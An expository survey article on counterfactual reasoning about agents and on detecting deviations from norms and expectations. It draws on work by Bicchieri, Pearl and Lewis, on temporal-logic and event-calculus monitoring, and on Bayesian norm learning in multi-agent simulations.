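# Counterfactual reasoning about other agents and the detection of deviations from expected behaviour

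## Expectations, deviations and counterfactuals

Counterfactual reasoning about other agents means trying to work out what would have happened if someone else had acted differently. People do this when they wonder whether the other driver could have prevented a car accident, and courts do it when they decide who must pay. It usually goes together with detecting deviations, which means comparing what an agent did with what others expected it to do. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all worked on parts of the subject, often separately and often using the same words for different things.

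### Agents, policies and traces

An agent is anything that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a person, a robot or a program. Agents share an environment when the actions of one can change what happens to another. Computer scientists often describe this as a game. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) defines a game by its agents, the states the environment can be in, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the probability of every possible next state for each combination of simultaneous actions.

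In their running example, two autonomous cars approach an uncontrolled junction in snow, car 1 from the east and car 2 from the south. Each can brake or not brake. Because of the snow, a car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. The cars crash only if neither stops. Both strongly want to avoid a crash but also want a short journey, so each has some reason to leave the braking to the other.

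| Car 1 | Car 2 | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| does not brake | does not brake | 1 |
| brakes | does not brake | 0.2 |
| does not brake | brakes | 0.6 |
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 |

The last figure is 0.2 × 0.6. This assumes that the slides are independent; a sheet of ice under both cars would make a double slide more likely. Even when both cars do all they can, they crash about one time in eight.

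A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed. It may leave room for chance: car 1 might brake nine times in ten when it sees another car coming. If each car tosses a fair coin to decide whether to brake, the four rows of the table are equally likely and the probability of a crash is their average, 0.48. A trace is the record of states and actions in one run of the system, for instance "both cars approach; car 1 does not brake, car 2 brakes; crash". (Mu and Najib call the policy a strategy and the trace a history.)

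Observers usually want to know an agent's policy, but they have only traces of its behaviour, and inferring a policy from a trace is uncertain. A single trace in which car 1 fails to brake is consistent with a policy of never braking and with the policy of braking nine times in ten. Traces also don't record what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. When neither car brakes, the trace doesn't show whether car 2 would have managed to stop if it had braked.

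### Two kinds of expectation

A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits behaviour and that agents can break. Speed limits are norms, unlike physical constraints such as friction. A norm is also more than a pattern in what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. Starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could ask them to share the catch. An observer would have seen very little sharing, yet the norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone.

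The verb "expect" covers two attitudes towards a rule like this. One can expect a colleague to be late, in the sense of predicting it, and also expect them to be on time, in the sense of holding it against them if they are not. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has built a theory of social norms on a related distinction. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) defines an empirical expectation as the belief that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group conforms to the norm, and a normative expectation as the belief that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks one ought to conform and may punish those who do not. Both differ from a person's own opinion of the rule. Someone may find a dress code absurd and still know that their colleagues believe in it, and Bicchieri predicts that in such a conflict people will follow what they think the group believes.

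In this theory, a social norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they hold both expectations. A convention, such as a shared signalling code, needs only the empirical one. "Sufficiently large" is deliberately loose because some transgression is normal, and how much a group tolerates depends on the norm.

What people expect others to do can differ from what they think others ought to do. Bicchieri remarks that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, whereas nobody would accept an excuse of that form for an atrocity. In a residents' association where everyone agrees that members ought to pay but knows that few do, a member who doesn't pay is doing what the neighbours predict, even though they disapprove. A member who pays surprises everyone without wronging anyone. A treasurer who searched the accounts for unusual behaviour would therefore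 pick out the members who pay, and would need to check the accounts against the rules to pick out those who don't.

*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) tested whether people are guided by what they expect others to do or by what they expect others to think right when the two conflict. It used the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to split a sum of money with another. The researchers pushed the deciding players' beliefs about other deciders towards selfishness or fairness. When the two kinds of expectation conflicted, beliefs about what others did predicted a player's choice. Beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for beliefs about what others did. This result comes from one stylised game about money, but it fits the residents' association well.

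A deviation is behaviour that differs from an expectation of either kind. A violation is a deviation that breaks a norm in force. If most drivers at the snowy junction race through while agreeing that they ought to brake, a driver who brakes deviates but violates no norm. A monitor is anything that observes behaviour and reports violations, such as a treasurer, a traffic camera or a piece of software.

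Expectations can also be false. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members privately dislike a norm but keep following it because they mistake everyone else's conformity for approval. Her later work uses the term "reference network" for the people whose expectations count, meaning those whose conduct and judgements matter to the person choosing. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects that social norms often determine who belongs to that network (for example, why a mother-in-law's views on infant feeding carry weight), so individual expectations cannot fully explain what a norm is. This objection concerns the nature of norms and does not undermine the distinction between the two kinds of expectation.

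### Predictions, interventions and counterfactuals

Once an observer has found a deviation, the natural next question is "what if the agent had acted otherwise?" This is a counterfactual question, and it is easy to confuse with questions about association or intervention. Pearl (2018) treats these as three separate levels of causal question in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

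Association is the level of prediction. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that one has seen x. Suppose someone logs every encounter at the junction over a winter. The log might well show that cars that brake crash more often than cars that do not, because drivers brake when the road is at its worst. Forecasts based on the log could be accurate, but telling drivers not to brake would be terrible advice.

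Intervention is the level of causal reasoning used in experiments and plans. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets x, regardless of what would otherwise have determined x. The figures in the table are probabilities of this kind. When car 2 is braking, making car 1 brake as well lowers the probability of a crash from 0.6 to 0.12. This is an average effect over many runs on the same snow.

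A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Pearl writes it as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was in fact y′. In one crash, for example, car 1 did not brake and car 2 did. Car 2 must have slid, because the cars collided even though it braked. If car 1 had braked and car 2 had still slid, the cars would have collided only if car 1 had slid too, so the probability of a collision is 0.2. The table gives 0.12 for two braking cars because it does not take into account that car 2 slid in this crash.

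If the same two actions had ended without a crash, car 2 must have stopped, and the probability of a crash would still have been 0 if car 1 had braked. The first case has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, so the two answers average to the interventional figure, 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. An average effect can therefore be correct even if it differs from the effect in every individual case.

Pearl argues that a model that can answer counterfactual questions, the top level, can also answer the other two kinds, but that observation alone cannot reveal the effects of interventions, and experiments alone cannot settle what would have happened in a past case. Nobody can go back and withhold a drug from patients who already received it. Answering counterfactual questions requires further knowledge of how the outcome comes about, typically in the form of a structural causal model, a set of equations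 that compute each variable from its causes and from unobserved noise. Counterfactual questions can also be about groups. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives their form as the distribution of an outcome under one treatment among those who in fact received another. At the junction, this is the crash rate the non-braking cars would have had if they had braked. It may differ from the rate for cars in general if the cars that do not brake are also the ones with bad tyres.

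### The closest possible world

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals around 1970, before computer scientists had algorithms for them. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in all the worlds closest to the actual one in which A holds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity. To evaluate "if I had struck this match, it would have lit", we consider worlds much like ours in which somebody strikes the match, and ignore those where the oxygen has also vanished. This explains why adding a condition can reverse the verdict. "If I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because the closest worlds where that happens are less similar to ours, and the match doesn't light in them.

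Similarity proved hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts an objection by Kit Fine. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, but a world in which a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins is. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking respects of similarity. Large breaches of natural law count most against a world, a perfect match with actual history over a long stretch counts strongly in its favour, and an approximate match in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

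A coin toss is a hard case for the ranking. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, most people accept that you would have won if you had bet. That judgment holds the result of the toss fixed, even though it came after the two histories diverged. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. The junction example has the same structure. The answer is 0.12 if chance events are redrawn from the moment car 1 brakes, and 0.2 if car 2's slide is held fixed, like the result of the toss. The second answer seems better here because nothing car 1 does affects the grip of car 2's tyres.

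Chance causes a further difficulty, because in some of the closest worlds in which car 1 brakes, it slides and crashes anyway. "Had car 1 braked, there would have been no crash" is therefore strictly false on Lewis's account. The philosopher Alan Hájek accepts the general consequence that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. For the cars, it is enough to claim that a crash would have been unlikely.

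### Four questions about one crash

After a crash, people tend to treat four questions as one: whether an agent deviated from expected behaviour, whether the outcome would have differed had it acted otherwise, whether its deviation caused the outcome, and how much of the outcome it is responsible for. The answers usually agree when a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, but at the junction they often differ.

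Suppose a local rule gives car 1 priority, so that only car 2 has to brake. Neither brakes, and they crash. Only car 2 has broken the rule. The cars would have avoided the crash with probability 0.8 if car 1 had braked, and with probability 0.4 if car 2 had. According to Pearl, civil courts test whether the injury would more likely than not have been absent but for the defendant's action. Car 1's failure to brake meets this test and car 2's does not, so a court that used only this test would hold car 1 responsible, even though it broke no rule. Negligence law avoids this result by also requiring a breach of duty.

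Suppose the norm now requires both cars to brake. A monitor that inferred violations from crashes would miss a violation if car 1 ignored the norm but car 2 braked and stopped, because there would be no crash. It would also wrongly report a violation if both cars braked but slid and crashed.

An event can also be a cause without making a difference to the outcome. Two cars both brake and stop with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. In that case, if either car had not braked, the other would still have stopped, so neither car's braking made a difference to the safe outcome. It would be odd to conclude that braking had nothing to do with that outcome. Yet the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, on which one event causes another exactly when the second would not have occurred without the first, implies that neither car's braking was a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,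 philosophers now generally agree that this theory needs refinement. If everyone expected both cars to race through, each car's braking was also a deviation that made no difference to the safe outcome.

Sometimes a trace cannot establish whether a violation caused the outcome. Suppose car 1 brakes and slides, car 2 does not brake, and they crash. Car 2 clearly violated the norm, but even if it had braked, it would have slid into the junction with probability 0.6.

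Responsibility also depends on what each agent was able to do. When neither car brakes, both commit the same violation, and the crash requires both violations. Mu and Najib still assign car 1 the larger responsibility share, which measures how much of the outcome is attributed to an agent, because car 1 had the better chance of stopping. They also consider a case where car 2 can stop with certainty. If both cars then follow the same policy, which sometimes fails to brake, and they collide, Mu and Najib find it reasonable to hold car 2 more responsible, even though the trace of the crash could be identical.

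## Stating what an agent is expected to do

A rule such as "both cars must brake at the junction" is easy to check against a trace because it concerns one action at one moment. Many rules apply over a longer period. A reader has three weeks to return a library book, and a publisher that has sold a year's subscription must send the subscriber an issue every month. A program that monitors such rules needs them in a form that determines, at every point in the trace, whether the agent has complied, has failed to comply or still has time.

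### Triggers, contents and deadlines

A conditional obligation has a trigger, which brings it into force; a content, which the agent must bring about; and a deadline. In "A reader who borrows a book must return it before the due date passes", borrowing the book is the trigger, returning it is the content, and the due date is the deadline. A prohibition also has a trigger, but its content is something the agent must not bring about, and it may have an end point instead of a deadline.

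Suppose a reader borrows a book on Monday and it is due on Wednesday. The obligation to return it comes into force on Monday and stays pending through Tuesday, when nothing happens. If the reader returns the book on Wednesday, the obligation is fulfilled. If not, a violation occurs on Thursday, when the due date has passed, and returning the book on Friday does not undo it.

*Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* (Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos, 2011) expresses the content and deadline of an obligation in a single formula. If r means "the reader returns the book" and d means "the due date has passed", the obligation to return the book on time is ¬d U (r ∧ ¬d), where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The formula is true if the reader returns the book before d becomes true. It is written in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states and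 also has operators for "next", "eventually" and "always".

If an obligation has no deadline, a monitor can never report it as violated, because a reader who has kept a library book for ten years may still return it tomorrow. An agent can break a prohibition that has no end point, but can never finish complying with it. Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues (2011) address both problems in *Event Condition Expectation (ECE-) Rules for Monitoring Observable Systems*. Once their program is told that no more events will come, it treats every outstanding obligation as violated and every unbroken prohibition as fulfilled.

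Their rules can also let an agent make up for a violation. In one example, a mail server must acknowledge a greeting within ten seconds. If it doesn't, it can still send a "ready" message within two minutes of the greeting, and the program then stops counting the missed acknowledgement against it.

### Judging without hindsight

Suppose a merchant expects a customer who has placed an order not to place another until they have paid. Cranefield and Winikoff (2008), in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*, write such rules as λ → Exp(ρ), where λ is a condition on the past and present and ρ is a constraint on the future. Exp marks the constraint as expected, because it may not come true. The merchant's rule is o → Exp(○(¬o U p)), where o stands for an order, p for a payment, ○ for "from the next state" and U for "until".

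In one trace, the customer orders in state 1, does nothing in state 2, pays in state 3 and orders again in state 4. Someone reading the whole trace afterwards can see that the constraint was already true in state 1, but it would be wrong to record it as fulfilled there, because the customer could still have ordered again without paying. Cranefield and Winikoff therefore cut the trace off after the state being examined. If the states up to that point are enough to prove the constraint true, the expectation is fulfilled in that state, and if they are enough to prove it false, the expectation is violated. Otherwise the expectation carries over to the next state. Auditing an old log therefore gives the same verdicts for the same states as monitoring the events live.

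The logic has two tests for formulas on a shortened trace. When evaluating a formula would require states beyond the cut, the strict test counts it as false and the lenient test counts it as true. The negation of a formula passes the strict test only if the formula itself fails the lenient one. If failing the strict test were enough, missing states would count as proof that the customer had broken the rule.

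An expectation that carries over usually needs rewriting, because "from the next state" refers to a different moment one state later. The method for this is formula progression, which Bacchus and Kabanza introduced for a planning program. It takes a formula and the current state and produces what the formula still requires from the next state on:

- A simple proposition becomes "true" or "false", depending on whether it holds now.
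- ○φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), where ∨ means "or" and φ′ and ψ′ are the rewritten forms of φ and ψ.

Bacchus and Kabanza proved that the original formula is true in one state exactly when the rewritten formula is true in the next. Under the merchant's rule, the first order creates an expectation that changes as follows.

| State | Observation | Expectation in this state | Status |
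|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order | ○(¬o U p) | pending |
| 2 | nothing | ¬o U p | pending |
| 3 | payment | ¬o U p | fulfilled |

Now suppose the customer orders again in state 2. Neither p nor ¬o holds there, so ¬o U p reduces to "false", and the violation occurs in state 2. The new order also triggers the rule again, creating a new expectation, which the payment in state 3 fulfils. Because the program records the state in which each expectation arose, it can report one violation and one fulfilment for the same customer.

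Verdicts that do not depend on the future can themselves trigger rules. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a library that expects a reader to pay a fine after violating the rule on returning books. Other rules restrict an agent's access to resources until it has fulfilled an expectation, such as passing a test.

These formulas count states and do not measure time. Cranefield's (2005) *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems* had earlier used a logic with measured time. In its main example, a customer who pays within a week of receiving a quote can expect a weekly market report for 52 weeks, or until the customer cancels. Measuring time introduces a difficulty because two agents may have slightly different clocks and may observe the same event at different moments. Cranefield suggests using the time the sender sent a message, which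 is good enough when the intervals are much longer than the likely error.

Cranefield and Winikoff apply the same logic to expectations based on promises, formal commitments and regularities learned from experience. They say these expectations differ in how they arise and in what happens after a violation. Using one logic keeps the account simple, but "violation" then covers any failed expectation, including a failed prediction. In the residents' association where few members pay their dues, a program could monitor "members will not pay" and "members must pay" in exactly the same way. Its user would have to label the two rules to know which violations breach a norm.

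### The event calculus

Temporal formulas describe what should happen, but a monitor also needs a description of what events change. The event calculus is a logical language for writing one. Its users list which events occurred and when, and write rules for which events initiate or terminate which fluents, meaning properties that can change over time. Borrowing a book initiates the fluent "on loan" and returning it terminates that fluent. Fluents have inertia, meaning they stay the same until an event changes them, so users don't have to restate every day that the book is on loan.

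The expectation event calculus adds expectations to this language. One kind of fluent holds a conditional rule, and another holds an expectation that the rule has created. Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt (2023) explain in *Generalising Axelrod's Metanorms Game through the use of explicit domain-specific norms* that expectations have no inertia. The program progresses them from one state to the next and generates a fulfilment or violation event when one becomes true or false. These events can have effects like any other, such as making a witness aware of a violation.

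In *Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt, 2021), citizens choose between living on a flood plain and living on a plateau. If the government can tax plateau residents to compensate flood victims, each citizen does best to live on the plain, and each ends up with a payoff of 333. If the government commits to paying no compensation, each does best to live on the plateau and gets 365. The commitment is a rule that a citizen with flood damage will receive no compensation. When a flood causes damage, the rule creates the expectation that the government will not pay. Any payment would then be a violation, which citizens could use to revise their trust in the government.

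The simulated citizens moved to the plateau when the commitment was in place and to the plain when it was not. However, the researchers had supplied each game's equilibrium as the citizens' expectation about where others would live, so the result tests the software more than it tests any theory of cooperation.

The 2023 version also lets an agent compare two courses of action before choosing. A "what-if" query takes two lists of events and returns the fluents and events, including violations, that would follow from one list but not the other. Sengupta and colleagues use it in a game devised by Robert Axelrod, with norms that forbid defecting, require witnesses to punish defectors, and require punishment of witnesses who do not. When an agent finds that only defection would break a norm, it defects only if its "boldness" exceeds its chance of being seen. The query concerns what would follow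 from the present state, so it is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, which would be about a past case.

The program finds the culprit after a violation by reading the agent's name from the violated expectation. This works when the expectation is about one agent's action, such as "agent 3 never defects", but it would not work for an expectation such as "the cars do not crash", which does not name an agent.

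### Expected events in SCIFF

SCIFF, a framework from research on computational logic, represents expectations as hypotheses about events. It uses abduction, which is reasoning from observations to assumptions that would explain them or complete them. Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, write H(a, T) for an event a that the log records at time T, and E(a, T) for one that should occur at time T. Rules connect the two. If activity b has to follow activity a, the rule is

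H(a, T₁) → E(b, T₂) ∧ T₂ > T₁.

When the log contains event a, SCIFF generates an expectation that event b will happen later and looks for a recorded event that matches it. The right-hand side of a rule can also list alternatives. In a simplified version of the Italian procedure for a residence permit, a new arrival must take one of three routes, depending on nationality and length of stay. A log that mixes steps from mutually exclusive routes does not comply, regardless of what else may be missing from it. When observations are incomplete, SCIFF can also hypothesise unrecorded events.

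Expectations can also be negative, meaning that an event should not happen. Alberti, Lamma and Gavanelli (2006), in *Mapping deontic operators to abductive expectations*, translate obligations into positive expectations and prohibitions into negative ones. Expectations can also concern past events. In an example from *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), an agent that sends a price quote creates the expectation that somebody had already requested it.

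Every event in SCIFF has a time, so a deadline is an inequality between times. Cranefield and colleagues object that rules in the compliance checker from the same line of research cannot refer to the status of other expectations. A designer therefore could not write the library's rule directly as "a violation leads to a fine", and would have to specify the events that make up the violation.

### Commitments between named agents

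A commitment holds between particular agents, whereas a general norm applies to anyone who meets its condition. One agent, the debtor, commits to another, the creditor, to bring something about if a certain condition holds. In *Custard*, Chopra and Singh (2016) model a service that stores patients' health data. When a patient signs up, the service commits to authorising any third party within a day of the patient granting it access.

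The commitment begins when the patient signs up, but the service does not yet have to do anything. When the patient grants access to a health coach, the condition holds and the commitment is due. The service discharges the commitment by authorising the coach within a day and violates it by missing the deadline. If the condition can no longer be met, the commitment expires. Custard, the language Chopra and Singh designed for such rules, translates them into database queries, so the service or the patient can list all the commitments at a given stage.

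The direction of a commitment determines who may complain if it is violated. The service is accountable to the patient, who can demand an explanation if the coach never gets access. In the logics described so far, a violation is only a fact about the trace. Chopra and Singh extend direction to other norms. Their service prohibits the coach from forwarding patient data, which makes the coach accountable to the service. The service also commits to the patient that it will declare the coach "out of compliance" after more than two such violations in a year. A patient whose coach forwards data three times in a year can therefore hold the service to that commitment, even though the prohibition was between the service and the coach.

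Some social norms have no creditor. For example, if a neighbourhood expects people to clear snow from the pavement, it may be unclear who is owed an explanation when a resident fails to do so. A general rule is enough to detect the violation, but it does not determine who should respond.

### Explaining a sanction

*Constraint-driven abductive explanations as a mechanism for reflective normative reasoning* (Lloyd and Lewis, 2026) adapts the event calculus to explain what a punishment was for. It starts from a version by Murray Shanahan that works backwards from a fluent, such as "the tank is empty", to find sequences of events that could have brought it about. Shanahan's version could not explain the events themselves, such as why somebody drained the tank.

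Lloyd and Lewis add preconditions to actions. A precondition is either a fluent that must hold beforehand or an action that must already have taken place. Before hypothesising an action, the program looks for ways to satisfy its preconditions. In Shanahan's example of a chemical plant, operators can make the plant safe either by turning off the boiler or by opening a valve, along with some further steps. If celebrating has "the plant is safe" as a precondition, the program finds three explanations of a celebration, one for each way of making the plant safe and one in which people celebrate for no recorded reason.

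The social example is a norm that residents bring their empty rubbish bins in from the street after collection. Following Bicchieri's theory, Lloyd and Lewis represent the empirical and normative expectations as separate fluents. Both are preconditions for bringing a bin in, and so is the fact that the collectors have emptied it. If either expectation is missing, the norm is not active and residents have no obligation to bring their bins in.

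Punishing a resident is also an action with preconditions. It has an empirical and a normative expectation of its own, and it requires that the collection has taken place and that people believe residents ought to bring their bins in. The sanction is unspecified and could be anything from a disapproving look to a fine.

The question "why was I sanctioned?" becomes a request to explain a sanction at time t, and the program returns two explanations. In the first, somebody put the bin out, the collectors emptied it, and the sanction followed. Lloyd and Lewis interpret this as a sanction for failing to bring the bin in. In the second, nothing came before the sanction. They interpret this as a sanction without normative justification, at least from the resident's point of view, and it might prompt the resident to look for a norm they did not know about.

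The first interpretation assumes more than the program's rules state. The preconditions printed in the paper do not require the bin to still be on the street when the sanction occurs, and the explanation does not include the resident's failure to act. The program would give the same explanation if a neighbour mistakenly punished a resident who had brought the bin in promptly. Adding a precondition that the bin is still out would make the rules fit the interpretation.

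The second explanation is not very informative either, since the program also returned an unprompted version of the celebration. Its appearance is not evidence that a sanction was unjustified. To conclude that, the resident would need a reason to reject the other explanation, and the program has no method for choosing among explanations.

Lloyd and Lewis acknowledge this gap and several other limitations. Their example has a single narrative of events, assumes complete information, and uses expectations that never change or conflict. The program does not add an accepted explanation to what the agent believes, and it cannot revise its own rules when it finds no explanation. The work shows how an explanation can bring in expectations as well as physical causes, but the researchers have tried the approach only on small constructed examples.

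### When an agent believes it complied

Suppose the collectors come late, while a resident is away, and the resident leaves the bin on the street overnight because they assume it is still full. The resident has violated the norm but believes otherwise, and a monitor with a single list of events cannot distinguish this case from deliberate neglect. Lloyd and Lewis raise this objection to their own framework and suggest that a response to a violation should consider what the agent believed.

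*Why Was I Sanctioned?*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), had already sketched a remedy. An agent would keep one record of the events it has perceived and another of the events it believes another agent has perceived, and could apply the same rules to either. In the neighbour's own record, the collectors have emptied the bin, so the resident should have brought it in. In the record the neighbour keeps for the resident, the collection is missing, so the precondition for bringing the bin in does not hold. The neighbour can conclude that the resident made an honest mistake, and might mention the bin instead of complaining.

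The resident could use the same method to understand a sanction. According to studies that Lloyd and Lewis cite, people sometimes punish others in error, out of blind revenge, or in retaliation for an earlier punishment. If the resident brought the bin in but the neighbour did not see it, the neighbour's record would still show a bin on the street. The resident could then explain the sanction as a reaction to a violation that never happened.

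Part of the logical groundwork already exists. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action in an Epistemic Event Calculus* (Miller, Morgenstern and Patkos, 2013) presents a version of the event calculus in which agents learn about events by sensing them. Lloyd and Lewis have written software that bases explanations on an agent's initial beliefs and the events observed since, but it does not include the preconditions from the bin example.

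Keeping records for other agents takes a lot of resources. Lloyd and Lewis think it may be feasible for pairs and small groups, while members of larger groups might do it only to correct a misunderstanding. The records are also guesses, because the neighbour did not see what the resident saw, and a resident who wants to avoid a complaint has a reason to claim ignorance. Even an accurate record would not settle whether ignorance is an excuse. If the norm also requires residents to check whether the collectors have come, a resident who never looked has broken that part of it, whatever they believed about the bin.

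## Inferring the rules from what others do

A program can check a trace only against rules that somebody has given it. People who start a job or move to another country rarely get a full list of the rules, and they learn many of them by watching others. But the behaviour they see depends on what people want as well as on the rules. Someone who walks past an apple tree without picking anything may be obeying a rule or may not be hungry.

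A newcomer can begin to infer the rules by asking what someone would have done if there had been no rule. If a hungry person would almost certainly have picked an apple, leaving it is evidence of a rule, but it is hardly evidence if the person dislikes apples.

### Forgoing an easy gain

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a simulated orchard in which software agents learn rules this way. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory, and its appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". One rule forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. Others require cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty and farmers to pay the cleaners.

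Formally, a norm here is a function that takes an agent's trace so far and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. The input is the whole trace because an obligation may allow an agent 20 or 30 steps to act.

The learner assumes that everyone follows the same norms nearly all the time, so it can pool observations of different agents. It also assumes that the others already know the norms for certain. This is false when some of them are newcomers too, but it saves the learner from working out what each agent believes.

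To interpret an action, the learner has to predict how agents would behave with and without a given rule. It assumes that they plan for reward, that breaking a rule has a cost for them, and that they choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the value the agent can expect from it. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds of the rule = old odds × P(action | rule) / P(action | no rule).

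In the study, an apple is worth 1, breaking a rule subtracts 1, and each candidate rule starts with a probability of 0.05. Suppose an agent stands beside an apple in another agent's territory, and ignore the small penalty for moving and any later consequences. If no rule forbids taking the apple, taking it is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, so the agent leaves it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If a rule does forbid it, taking the apple is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as leaving it, so the agent leaves it with probability 0.5. Seeing the agent leave the apple therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.5/0.27, or 1.86, and raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.09.

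The learner starts to obey a rule when its probability reaches 0.95. In this simplified case that takes ten such observations in a row, which bring the probability to 0.963. If the next agent takes the apple, the probability falls to 0.947 and the learner stops obeying.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much the agent wanted the apple:

| Value of the apple to the agent | Chance of leaving it, no rule | Chance of leaving it, rule | Odds of the rule multiply by |
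|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (dislikes it) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 2.69 |

The newcomer can answer the question using the chance that an agent of this kind leaves the apple when there is no rule, but this is only a prediction about such agents, not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

### Sixty-eight possible rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the learner 68 candidate rules. Any combination of them might be in force, which makes about 3 × 10²⁰ possibilities, too many to compare. The learner therefore uses a mean-field approximation, keeping a separate probability for each rule and updating it as if no other rule existed.

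Updating the probability of each rule separately makes it harder to choose between overlapping explanations. When an agent passes up an apple in someone else's territory, this is evidence for three of the candidate rules: a ban on taking apples, a ban on entering other agents' territory, and a ban on taking apples there. Any one of them would explain what happened, so evidence for one should weaken the case for the other two, but separate updates make all three more probable.

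In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules. After 300 steps it had accepted, on average, 83% of the rules in force, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from accidental patterns. For instance, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. It also tended to miss the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners around the orchard to pay them and often failed, which the newcomer took as a sign that they had no duty to pay.

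The researchers then tested whether rules survive when experienced agents leave. Six agents, two in each role, had limited lifespans, and a newcomer replaced each one that died. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations often disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Everyone demonstrated the ban, whereas a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. In this experiment, agents also randomly chose a new set of rules to follow every ten steps, with probabilities proportional to their beliefs, so they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway and gave others less to learn from.

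Shared rules can also arise among learners with no experienced agents to watch. Three such learners came to agree on rules because each tried out guesses and the others took its behaviour as evidence. Many of these rules were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

### Learning from punishment

None of these agents punished anyone. When agents do punish violations, the punishment can be much stronger evidence of a rule than self-restraint is. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues studied agents that travel through a network of places under rules such as "never visit place n". Their method calculates the odds of each candidate rule against the hypothesis that there are no rules.

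The method allows for agents that punish others for private reasons, with a probability of 1% at each step. In the experiments, it also assumes that others notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice. Suppose an agent takes a step that a candidate rule would forbid. The odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 98 if a sanction follows, and fall by a factor of 50 if none does. These factors depend on near-certain enforcement. If others noticed and punished only one violation in ten, seeing a sanction would raise the odds by a factor of 11, and seeing none would lower them by only a tenth.

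The method also uses the routes agents choose, which requires the observer to know their goals and the routes open to them. If agents can reach a destination through b or c and always choose c, it is more probable that a rule forbids b or requires c. Their choices cannot show which, but a newcomer who only wants to comply can choose c in either case.

After 20 observations, between 57% and 67% of the routes the learner chose complied with the true rules, whether the agents it watched broke those rules 1% of the time or always. Two earlier methods, one relying on sanctions and the other on mostly compliant behaviour, did far worse because they inferred so many rules that they excluded nearly every permitted route. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison may not be entirely fair, because they wrote the true rules in their own method's language.

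*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Every agent can see a public record of who punished whom and in what circumstances, and uses it to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. An agent earns extra reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and receives a penalty for punishing any other behaviour.

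In one of the two games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of one colour grow faster the more of that colour there are, so the group does best by planting only one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more. Sometimes they settled on blue, which was nobody's favourite, because early chance patterns of planting and punishment had reinforced themselves.

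The berry agents trained for hundreds of millions of steps, while a newcomer learned most of the orchard rules in fewer than 300. But the orchard learner had a large head start, because it began with an accurate model of its environment and a list of candidates that included the true rules. The berry agents had to learn to move, plant and punish, and had no existing norms to copy. The orchard learner also had to know what an apple was worth to interpret a decision to pass one up, while the berry agents' classifier didn't need to know what anyone wanted.

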